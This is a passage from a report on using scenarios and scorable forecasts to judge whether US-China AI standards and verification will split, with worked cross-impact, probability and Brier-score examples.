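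| Aires Gomes and colleagues | As one of four axes | Weaker enforcement across borders, more autonomy within them |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | It is not one of the three variables | They propose international cooperation as the response to three of the five scenarios |
| Clingendael | As part of the story | Safety coordination collapses |
| Ojanen and colleagues | As a survey question | Most want strong global governance, but few expect it |
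| Bertolotti and Mari | In the model's answers | Geopolitical tension is a main influence |

In "Augmented Growth", the most cooperative British scenario, allies including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners have agreed on safety standards, but countries comply only partly and compliance is hard to verify. In "Open Frontier", the market causes the split. Chinese models become the default outside the United States and Europe, so China in practice sets the standards across most regions.

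The British scale combines conditions that don't always occur together. A score of 5 means shared standards and fairly stable supply chains, so the outcome in 5G, a shared standard with excluded suppliers, has no obvious place on the scale.

Verification matters most in the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. In one ending, the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty in 2031, and an enlarged International Atomic Energy Agency enforces it with audits and inspections. In another, a US-China pause on releasing stronger models weakens, partly because neither side can be sure that hardware checks would work. The "Arms race" scenario assumes that nobody can reliably check who is training which model, so when a proposed pause later fails over verification, that isn't evidence that real verification would fail.

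Rivalry between the United States and China appears in nearly all of this work, but many of the same people took part, so it doesn't amount to six or seven independent warnings. Both people who wrote the CIGI report were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations. So were Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, who also advised or reviewed the British exercise. One of the CEPS participants worked at the Centre, and the CIGI report cites the Centre's scenarios.

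The British report also lists continued global competition among its findings, but none of its scenarios could have produced a different result, because even the best score on its cooperation scale assumes that strategic competition persists. The report gives universal support for industry safety standards as an example of an event that nobody expects.

The British, Canadian and Centre exercises are closer to one source than to three. Their shared assumption may well be right, and experts who know each other can agree because the evidence is good. A team could test how much depends on the assumption by writing a scenario without it, in which the main dispute over test evidence might be between Brussels and Washington, after a large European fine on an American developer.

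### A worked cross-impact balance

A cross-impact balance requires experts to put their views of cause and effect into numbers. They choose a few descriptors, give each at least two possible states, and score how strongly each state favours or hinders the states of the other descriptors. A combination of one state per descriptor is self-consistent if each state gets at least as much support from the others as any alternative state of the same descriptor would.

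This example has three descriptors for the end of 2031:

- **A, US-China relations:** managed (A1) or hostile (A2).
- **B, interstate verification:** trusted (B1) or not trusted (B2).
- **C, AI standards:** a common core (C1) or rival standards (C2).

All the scores are illustrative. Each row shows how one state affects the first state of the other descriptors.

| Effect of | on managed relations (A1) | on trusted verification (B1) | on common standards (C1) |
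|---|---|---|---|
| A1, managed relations | – | +1 | +2 |
| A2, hostile relations | – | −2 | −2 |
| B1, trusted verification | +1 | – | +1 |
| B2, untrusted verification | −1 | – | −1 |
| C1, common standards | +2 | 0 | – |
| C2, rival standards | −2 | 0 | – |

The alternative state gets the same score with the opposite sign. For example, hostile relations give −2 to trusted verification, so they give +2 to untrusted verification.

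A1-B2-C1 is consistent only if the total support for each descriptor favours the state included in the combination. Relations get −1 from untrusted verification and +2 from common standards, and the total of +1 favours managed relations, which the combination includes. Standards get +2 from managed relations and −1 from untrusted verification, and the total of +1 favours a common core, which is also included. Verification gets +1 from managed relations and 0 from common standards, and the total of +1 favours trusted verification. The combination includes untrusted verification, so it fails the check.

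| Combination | Total for A1 | Total for B1 | Total for C1 | States the totals favour | Self-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1-B1-C1 | +3 | +1 | +3 | A1-B1-C1 | Yes |
| A1-B1-C2 | −1 | +1 | +3 | A2-B1-C1 | No |
| A1-B2-C1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | A1-B1-C1 | No |
| A1-B2-C2 | −3 | +1 | +1 | A2-B1-C1 | No |
| A2-B1-C1 | +3 | −2 | −1 | A1-B2-C2 | No |
| A2-B1-C2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | A2-B2-C2 | No |
| A2-B2-C1 | +1 | −2 | −3 | A1-B2-C2 | No |
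| A2-B2-C2 | −3 | −2 | −3 | A2-B2-C2 | Yes |

Only two combinations pass, one in which relations, verification and standards all go well and one in which they all go badly. A reader could take this as a finding that cooperation on AI succeeds or fails in all three areas together.

Suppose one expert objects to the −2 for the effect of hostile relations on trusted verification. She argues that the score should be +1 because hostile governments need checks more than friendly ones do. The total for B1 in the last four rows then becomes +1. A2-B2-C2 fails, because its total now favours trusted verification, and A2-B1-C2 passes. The bad future now combines rival standards with trusted verification. Companies would still repeat their safety tests in each bloc, but the two governments could check compliance with a limit on compute. A government that expected this future would keep paying for monitoring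 devices even after giving up on common test standards.

One disputed judgement therefore determines the result. Any negative score produces the original bad future, any positive score produces the new one, and a score of 0 allows both. Other judgements matter much less. For example, if verification had no effect on standards, the same two combinations would still pass. The experts should therefore spend their time on the disputed score.

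People who disagree about whether hostility between regions helps or hinders verification may be arguing about different things. Hostility can increase demand for verification while making governments less willing to admit inspectors, and trusted verification needs both demand and access. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that rivals can agree to inspections, but relations between Washington and Moscow were already improving by then, so either side of the argument could cite it.

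The matrix may also lack a descriptor for verification technology. The British "Augmented Growth" scenario resembles A1-B2-C1, which fails with either score. If the experts added that descriptor and gave unready technology a score of −2 on trusted verification, the total for B1 would fall from +1 to −1 and A1-B2-C1 could pass. With only two states for standards, the matrix also can't distinguish a split between two blocs from the three separate ecosystems that Lin, Hua and Ying expect. And as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, the method gives an end state but not the events that lead to it, which someone still has to write.

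The team should publish both futures and name the score that separates them. Averaging the experts' scores would hide one future without settling the dispute, because the average of −2 and +1 is −0.5, which produces only the original bad future.

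## Why a convincing scenario is not a forecast

How well a scenario reads is a poor guide to how likely it is, because the details that make it believable also make it less probable. A government deciding which of two published scenarios is more likely may still pick the one that reads better.

In an invented scenario, the United States stops accepting Chinese evidence of AI safety. The scenario has five steps, and each has an illustrative 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

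| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The US-China trade truce lapses in January 2027 | 70% | 70% |
| 2. The AI dialogue stops | 70% | 49% |
| 3. An American AI agent shuts down a Chinese port, and Beijing takes it for an attack | 70% | 34% |
| 4. China forbids its developers to send test records abroad | 70% | 24% |
| 5. American authorities refuse Chinese safety reports because they can't check them | 70% | 17% |

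If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has only about a one in six chance, even though every step is more likely than not. For the whole scenario to be as likely as not, each step would need a chance of about 87%.

The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). This holds however closely the events are connected, because every future in which the truce lapses and the dialogue stops is also a future in which the truce lapses.

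The 17% is the chance of an American refusal by this route alone. A spying case, a new law or an election could also lead to one. If there were ten independent causes, each with a 5% chance of producing a refusal, the chance of a refusal would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A reader who knows only one scenario can therefore overestimate how likely it is and still underestimate the overall chance of a refusal.

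### What a plausible cause does to an estimate

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) coined the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. They tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

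One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, even though it excluded any suspension without an invasion.

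Two more questions had the same pattern. The second of them went to 245 Canadian students.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Nobody in these experiments saw both versions of a question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The forecasters who read only about a diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland, and the others may have learned something useful from the longer version. In that case, 0.14% was too low, rather than 0.47% too high, but the experiment can't show whether this happened.

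Other tests in the paper showed both options to the same person. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second option. In another group, only 29% made the mistake when the heart attack and the age described two different men. The link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to have caused much of the error.

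Tversky and Kahneman explain that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. The first judgement then raises their estimate of the second. A reader of the truce story may be judging whether Beijing would stop the AI dialogue if the truce lapsed, and could confidently answer yes even if the truce probably won't lapse.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer partly blamed how researchers worded their questions. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, he argued that many such biases disappear when the questions use frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking for percentages did not eliminate the error in one of the 1983 tests, where 65% of 147 students gave a higher figure for the share of men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for the share who had had a heart attack at any age.

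Spelling out the logic seems to work better. When 88 students were given a problem about betting on sequences of dice rolls, 76% accepted the argument that a long sequence can't be more probable than a shorter one it contains. A team that wants estimates from its readers should therefore print the outcome next to the story and explain that the story is only one way the outcome could happen.

### Several stories about the same outcome

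A set of scenarios can also raise probability estimates by "unpacking" an outcome, which means replacing a general description with a list of specific cases. The real probability does not change, but people tend to judge death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" more likely than death from "a natural cause".

Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence a person has in mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

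s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose an official gives "a split by 2031" a support of 2 and "no split" a support of 8 (illustrative numbers). She puts the chance of a split at 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. A colleague asks her about "a split after a trade quarrel, an AI accident, a change in the law or anything else". The list brings more reasons to mind, and her support for a split rises to 4. Her estimate becomes 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, although she has learned nothing new about the world. If the colleague also listed ways a split could fail to happen, and this doubled her support for "no split" to 16, her estimate would return to 4 ÷ 20, or 20%.

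If workshop participants write four stories about division and one about cooperation, they may leave more worried about a split simply because they spent most of the day imagining it.

The effect is too irregular for a simple correction, such as taking a third off every estimate. Support theory predicts that a person's probability estimates for an event and its opposite will add up to 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the total was sometimes more and sometimes less than 100%.

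### The experts whom scenarios misled

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts consider scenarios and compared their estimates before and after. This was part of a forecasting study of almost 20 years, described in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories. Foxes usually made better forecasts.

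In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for this simple question added up to about 100%, as they should. The experts then gave a probability to each of many detailed paths, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that these probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes.

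Econlib (2006), an economics website, reports that foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors, presumably because they knew enough to find a believable route to almost any outcome. The hedgehogs dismissed most of the scenarios, which protected them from this error but also meant the exercise did little to open their minds.

Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% does not solve the problem. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After reading six stories about a break-up, she still gives unity 80% but now gives each story 13%, for a total of 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 leaves unity at 51% and a break-up at 49%. These numbers are illustrative, but Tetlock found a similar problem. After the experts adjusted their estimates, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

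The faulty sums are stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because probabilities that add up to 209% are wrong whatever happens. The accuracy scores depend on the outcomes of a few cases, mainly Canada and a second exercise on Japan's economy. Canada stayed together, so anyone who had raised the chance of a break-up scored badly. But Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, and a slightly different result could have made the same experts look right.

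### Whether scenarios help at all

Many people who build scenarios would reply that Tetlock tested scenarios for a purpose they weren't designed to serve. A scenario is supposed to make people notice a neglected possibility, expose hidden assumptions and prepare a response. Tversky and Kahneman accept much of this. They write that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but can be highly misleading as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

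*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), makes a stronger case for scenarios. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the report recommends that governments prepare for advanced AI in the same way. It argues that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance, while a good scenario at least describes how the policy might matter. The report does not test whether officials who use scenarios make better decisions. Language models drafted most of it under the direction of human researchers.

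Advocates also claim that scenarios reduce overconfidence and other biases. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence "mixed" on whether scenario planning counters tunnel vision and anchoring, the habit of staying too close to one's first assumption.

The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that Tetlock helped to lead, trained forecasters for less than an hour a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes the training as a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their judgement.

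The scenario course covered assumptions, drivers, and best and worst cases. It also taught forecasters that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, a rule that Tetlock's experts broke. Scenarios may do less harm, and perhaps some good, when people learn to handle probabilities at the same time. But because the course taught both skills, we can't tell how much the scenarios contributed.

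Shell's experience before the 1973 oil embargo is weaker evidence still. It is one success, and people remember it because the embargo happened. To test whether scenarios improve decisions, a researcher would need to compare similar organisations facing the same decision, some with scenarios and some without, using a measure of success fixed in advance. The measure would have to fit the scenarios' purpose. If a government wants them to prepare officials for an AI incident, for example, the researcher could time how long officials take to find the right contact in a drill.

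### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Climate researchers have argued for more than 20 years about whether anyone can say how likely a scenario is. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them.

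Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in 2001 to scenarios presented without probabilities. An engineer who designs a sea wall needs to know whether the highest projection is as likely as the middle one, which a list of possibilities doesn't show. If the experts decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own, perhaps to suit their politics.

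Some later work supports Schneider. To calculate future warming, researchers treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weighting makes the probability of an outcome depend on how many scenarios of that kind somebody chose to write, even though it looks neutral. Two of the five British AI scenarios have the worst score for fragmentation, so equal weights would make the chance of that outcome 40%. Without any change in the world, the figure would rise to 50% if the officials wrote one more such scenario.

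In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) took the opposite view, that scientists should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC scenarios, so he was also defending his own report. But a serious argument supports their position. Future emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made, and nobody can run the century many times and count the results.

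People also react to what they read about the future. Dessai and Hulme (2004) consider such reactions largely unpredictable in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*. If a respected institute announced an 80% chance that AI regimes would split, companies might build a separate laboratory for each bloc and so help cause the split. Governments might just as easily hurry to prevent it.

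Nakicenovic returned to the dispute with Lempert and other colleagues in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They use "deep uncertainty" for cases where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results. AI regimes seem to fit, since experts can disagree even about whether hostility between governments helps or hinders verification. Lempert and colleagues warn that officials will trust whichever expert probabilities suit their existing views, and may mistake a number for a fact about the world.

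One proposed alternative is to start with a policy. Analysts look for futures in which it would fail, then work out how likely those futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice. Suppose a country's AI laboratory would pay €2 million more to keep full test records, and would save €10 million if several blocs demanded their own tests but nothing otherwise. Keeping the records is worthwhile if the chance of that demand is above 20%. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 35% or 60% might still agree that it is above 20%.

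This method returns to a probability at the end, but it can be rough. Lempert and colleagues admit that it is in many respects more subjective than the usual approach, because someone has to choose which futures to leave the policy exposed to. They also think ordinary probabilities work better when science can define the limits of a problem, or when there are few ways to hedge.

The dispute resumed in *Nature* in 2020, when *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* argued for early steps that leave room to change course and for strategies that work across many scenarios. It held that decision-makers can act sooner if they worry less about probabilities.

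The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, is a physical quantity, and Lempert and colleagues are content to describe it with probabilities. A story about a whole society contains so many details that no real future will match it, so giving it a probability would mean very little. Some questions about AI regimes fall in between, such as whether the trade truce will last beyond January 2027. Schneider's argument is strong for dated events like this, and Grubler and Nakicenovic's is strong for complete stories.

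### Taking a story apart

Here is the earlier example again, written the way it might appear in a scenario report:

1. The trade truce between the United States and China runs until 10 January 2027.
2. It lapses, and because the AI dialogue belongs to the trade talks, Beijing cancels both.
3. In an office near Tiananmen Square, a young official unplugs the telephone for AI emergencies.
4. A year later an American AI agent shuts down the port of Ningbo at three in the morning, and without a working channel Beijing takes the accident for an attack.
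5. China responds by forbidding its developers to send test records abroad.
6. Australia had already barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018.
7. American officials can't check the Chinese tests any more, so they refuse the reports.
8. By 2031 a hospital in Nairobi keeps two certificates for one scanner, in two differently coloured folders.

Each sentence is mainly evidence, a causal claim or colour:

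| Sentence | Kind | What a sceptical reader would ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence | The date is real, but does it make a lapse likely? |
| 2 | Causal claim | Why would the talks stop now, when the presidents discussed AI three days after new chip controls? |
| 3 | Colour | Would anything change without it? |
| 4 | Causal claim, with colour | Does the misunderstanding depend on the missing channel? |
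| 5 | Causal claim | Why would an attack on a port lead to a ban on sharing test records? |
| 6 | Evidence | Does a ban on a supplier tell us anything about test reports? |
| 7 | Causal claim | Could the officials run their own tests on an open model? |
| 8 | Colour | Why would Kenya ask for both certificates? |

Only two of the eight sentences are evidence, and both describe matters already settled by the end of 2026. They make the other six sound better founded than they are. The Huawei ban is a fair precedent for distrust between governments, but Australia was worried about who supplied the equipment, not the quality of a safety test.

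The port's name and the hour of the accident are included to help the reader picture it. Taken literally, they would make the scenario so specific that it would be very unlikely to happen, so the team should delete them before anyone estimates a probability.

Sentence 5 is the least convincing because it gives no reason for the ban. The writer could add one, such as a fear that test records would reveal weaknesses to foreign attackers. That would make the story easier to believe, but one more thing would have to be true.

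Another useful test is to write the opposite ending from the same beginning. After the accident at Ningbo, Beijing might demand test records from American developers and offer Chinese records in return. Both governments might then find they need a common format. If this version is about as convincing as the first, the shared opening gives no reason to expect one ending over the other.

### Checklist for using a scenario

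| Claim | Can a scenario support it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Possibility:** this could happen | Yes, if every step is feasible | Check that each actor has the legal power, money and time to do what the story requires |
| **Mechanism:** this is how it could happen | Yes, as a proposal | Look for a past case of each causal link, and for one where the link failed |
| **Early signs:** this is what to watch for | Yes, if the sign is rarer in other scenarios | Write down where the sign would appear, and who would look for it |
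| **Likelihood:** this will probably happen | No | Ask about the bare outcome, with a date, before anyone reads the story |
| **Ranking:** this future is likelier than that one | No | Don't compare stories by how vivid or detailed they are |
| **Completeness:** these are all the futures that matter | No | Keep a place for "something else", and list what the team left out to save time |

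## Turning scenarios into forecasts that can be scored

Scenarios suggest smaller events that forecasters can assign probabilities to, though they don't give the probability of a split itself. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed combining scenarios and forecasts in this way in *A Better Crystal Ball*. A team lists the early signs that would distinguish its scenarios. Forecasters estimate the chance of each sign, and the team revises its view of the scenarios as the answers come in.

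Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) illustrates the idea with COVID-19. In one scenario life soon returned to normal, and in another the virus lasted for years and undid globalisation. No president could prepare fully for both, but a forecast of air travel six months ahead would have helped show which was more likely. Air travel might recover while trade did not, so Scoblic and Tetlock recommend asking clusters of questions. Their essay is a proposal, so evidence on whether the method works has to come from projects that tried something similar.

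### From scenarios to measurable trends

CSET tried a simplified version on Foretell, its forecasting website. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, started from three scenarios for 2025, which differed in whether US-China tensions rose and whether the American AI industry boomed. They then worked in five steps:

1. They listed the trends that would lead to each scenario. Rising tensions led to two of the three.
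2. They chose measures for each trend. For tensions, these were trade, visas for highly accomplished Chinese citizens, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.
3. They collected past figures and asked the site's users to forecast the next ones. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. They expected US-China trade of $505 billion in 2021.
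4. They compared each forecast with a projection of the past figures. The trade forecast was $142 billion below the projection, whose 95% range was $156 billion wide. Dividing the first number by the second gives a "trend departure" of 0.9.
5. They averaged the results. The four measures of tension scored 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average was about 0.6 in the direction of more tension.

The forecasters also expected the US Defense Department to spend more on AI research than past figures implied. Both trends fitted the two scenarios with rising tensions, and Page and colleagues thought it was a close call which of those two was more likely. By 2025 tensions were high and the AI industry was booming, which matches one of those scenarios, but a single outcome can't show that the method works.

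A departure from a trend is also not a probability, and a measure can move for reasons unrelated to the scenario. Fewer visas in 2020 might have reflected consulates closed by the pandemic rather than hostility. In March 2021 CSET reported early results in which the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than projections from historical data. This result supports the forecasts of individual measures but not the step from measures to scenarios. Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme for the US government, in January 2022.

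*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) adds the useful step of rewriting a scenario when an answer contradicts one of its assumptions. The paper describes its approach as exploratory.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

CSET's staff chose the trends themselves, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts which events would change their minds and called the results "conditional trees". For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record). Everyone first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot.

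The researchers turned these events into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how a yes or a no would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which is high if the answer is likely to change the forecast a lot. An event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen therefore has a low value.

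McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those due from 2050 to 2070, theirs were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

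This was a fairly easy comparison, since people don't choose popular questions for what they reveal about extinction. The eight superforecasters also estimated how their own views would change, and nobody can check those estimates until the first answers arrive. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews to conduct and 75 questions to write.

Forecasts of AI risk can depend heavily on the kind of incident considered. In one result, the experts' figures implied that extinction was more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had done something like freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year. When a reader asked why such a warning wouldn't make governments more careful, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of its studies, a similar group thought that incidents with many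 deaths or great damage would lower the risk. A team studying AI standards should therefore ask about different kinds of incident separately.

It should also interview people who disagree about a split. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found that the questions most informative to people worried about AI were mostly different from those most informative to sceptics. An answer that settles one group's doubts may therefore not change the other group's views.

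### Three questions about a split

Nobody can score a forecast unless people on both sides of the argument would later agree on whether the event happened. These three questions cover test methods, acceptance of evidence and interstate verification:

| Question | Source for the answer | What counts | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US and Chinese governments publish a joint test protocol for frontier models by 31 December 2030? | Both governments' official websites | One text, or two matching texts published within a week, with the tasks, test conditions and scoring for at least one dangerous ability | A promise to exchange best practices; a protocol from universities; an ISO standard, unless both governments name it as their common test |
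| Between January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will a US federal agency adopt a binding rule against accepting AI safety reports from laboratories in mainland China? | The Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules | A final rule that names China or leaves it off a list of accepted countries, even if a court later suspends the rule | A draft; a ban on a Chinese model or supplier; the refusal of a single report |
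| Will American and Chinese inspectors each visit a data centre in the other country to check an AI agreement by 31 December 2031? | Statements by both governments | At least one visit in each direction, including visits by joint teams | A courtesy tour; satellite images; sensors without a visit |

Suppose two analysts had instead bet on whether the United States and China would "cooperate on AI testing" by 2030, and in 2029 officials from both countries showed each other slides about their methods but no results. One analyst could count the meeting as cooperation and the other could reply that nobody tested anything together, so both could claim to have been right. The question "Will AI standards split?" is ambiguous in the same way, because the two countries could vote for the same ISO standard in a year when each refused the other's certificates.

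A question also has to specify who must confirm an event for it to count. Good Judgment Open's *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025), about tariffs and export controls, required both countries to acknowledge the agreement publicly. Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* required only an announcement by the Trump administration. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is known only from Bessent's account, so it could meet Struct's requirement but not Good Judgment Open's.

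Even carefully worded questions produce borderline cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release because the models had already been released.

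### A worked forecast

Take the joint test protocol. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* suggests that meaningful international cooperation may become feasible only after serious incidents, so it makes sense to estimate the chance of a protocol with and without one. All the inputs here are invented:

- The chance of a serious AI incident, early enough to influence the talks, is 40%.
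- If there is an incident, the chance of a protocol by the end of 2030 is 25%.
- If there is no incident, the chance is 8%.

The forecast is (0.40 × 0.25) + (0.60 × 0.08) = 0.10 + 0.048 = 0.148, or 14.8%.

The 25% is the most debatable input, because an incident could also make the two governments less willing to work together. Here is the forecast with other values:

| Chance of a protocol after an incident | Forecast |
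|---|---|
| 5% (the incident causes a quarrel) | 6.8% |
| 8% (the incident makes no difference) | 8.0% |
| 25% | 14.8% |
| 45% (the incident brings the governments together) | 22.8% |

The 40% estimate depends on what counts as serious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If it did, the experts saw a 25% chance that this would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16%, and using that instead of 40% would lower the protocol forecast to about 11%.

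A workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute defined a "moderate catastrophe" much more loosely, as any disaster that led a head of state or senior minister from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. By that definition, 40% might be too low.

Asking about an incident is useful because the forecast would rise by 10.2 points if the incident happened and fall by 6.8 if it didn't, an average change of about 8 points after weighting by the chance of each. A war between the United States and China might rule out a protocol entirely, but if the chance of war were 2%, the answer to a question about it would move the forecast by only 0.6 points on average.

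### Base rates and new evidence

The team should derive the 8% from past cases before anyone reads a scenario. Suppose rivals agreed on a joint technical test in 2 of 25 comparable four-year periods without a crisis, or 8%. If a stricter analyst accepted only ten of those periods as comparable, including both successes, the base rate would be 20% and the forecast would rise to 22%. The team should therefore record which cases it counted and why.

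New evidence enters through Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the evidence would be in each kind of future. Suppose that in 2028 American and Chinese government institutes test the same open model and publish their results together. The team thinks this had a 60% chance of happening in futures that lead to a protocol and 20% in the others. The new forecast is:

(0.148 × 0.60) ÷ (0.148 × 0.60 + 0.852 × 0.20) = 0.34

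The forecast rises from 15% to 34%. If 2028 ends without any such test, the same method lowers it to 8%, because the absence of a test is also evidence. A sign that is equally likely in both kinds of future shouldn't change the estimate.

Research on earlier talks suggests what to look for. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude from a military agreement on maritime safety that US-China dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. One practical obstacle, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, is that neither government has an arrangement that combines the skill to test models with diplomatic and security authority. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries start with how to test for extreme risks, and notes that tests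 in both are still immature and mostly unstandardised.

The table applies these points to the first two questions about a split. The directions are judgements, and a team should attach its own numbers to them.

| Early sign | Joint protocol | US rule against Chinese reports | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI dialogue meets on schedule and discusses specific tests | Up | Slightly down | Officials are working on the right subject |
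| Each government puts testers and negotiators under one authority | Up | Little change | Someone can agree to technical details |
| Government institutes publish joint results on an open model | Up strongly | Down | They have already settled much of a protocol |
| An AI accident happens and both governments accept the same cause | Up | Unclear | A shared test becomes more valuable |
| One government blames the other for an AI accident | Down | Up | Distrust of the other side's evidence grows |
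| The trade truce lapses and the AI talks stop | Down | Up | The main channel closes |
| China or the United States bans the export of test records | Down | Up | Foreign officials can't check the results |
| The presidents issue another general statement on AI risk | Hardly any change | Hardly any change | They could do this whether or not a protocol was coming |

### Scoring the result

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. If the team rounds its forecast to 15%, there are two possible scores:

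- No protocol: (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225
- A protocol: (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the project's tournament used the original Brier score, which adds the errors for "yes" and "no". Both numbers would double under that version.

A poor score of 0.7225 on one question doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since events with a 15% chance do happen. It takes many questions to distinguish a careful forecaster from an overconfident one. Suppose the team gives 15% to 20 different questions and three of the events happen, as often as it predicted. Its average score is 0.1275. A second team that gave each event 2% would average about 0.144, slightly worse, even though it scored better on 17 of the 20 questions.

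### Existing forecasts of cooperation

Very few people have published forecasts about US-China cooperation on AI. Metaculus, a website where volunteers enter probabilities, has two similar questions about a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. *Forecasting AI Futures* covers whether both countries will be party to one, and *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers whether both will sign one. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* doesn't require China to take part. The closest match to the joint protocol is *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) on Manifold, where people bet with play money.

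| Event | Date of the figures | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China are party to an AI treaty (Metaculus) | August 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| The US and China sign an AI treaty (Metaculus) | January 2025 | 19 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035 |
| At least three G7 countries join a new AI safety organisation (Metaculus) | July 2026 | 86 | 35% before 2029 |
| The US and China commit to a shared safety benchmark (Manifold) | Spring 2026 | Apparently none | 25% by the end of 2027 |

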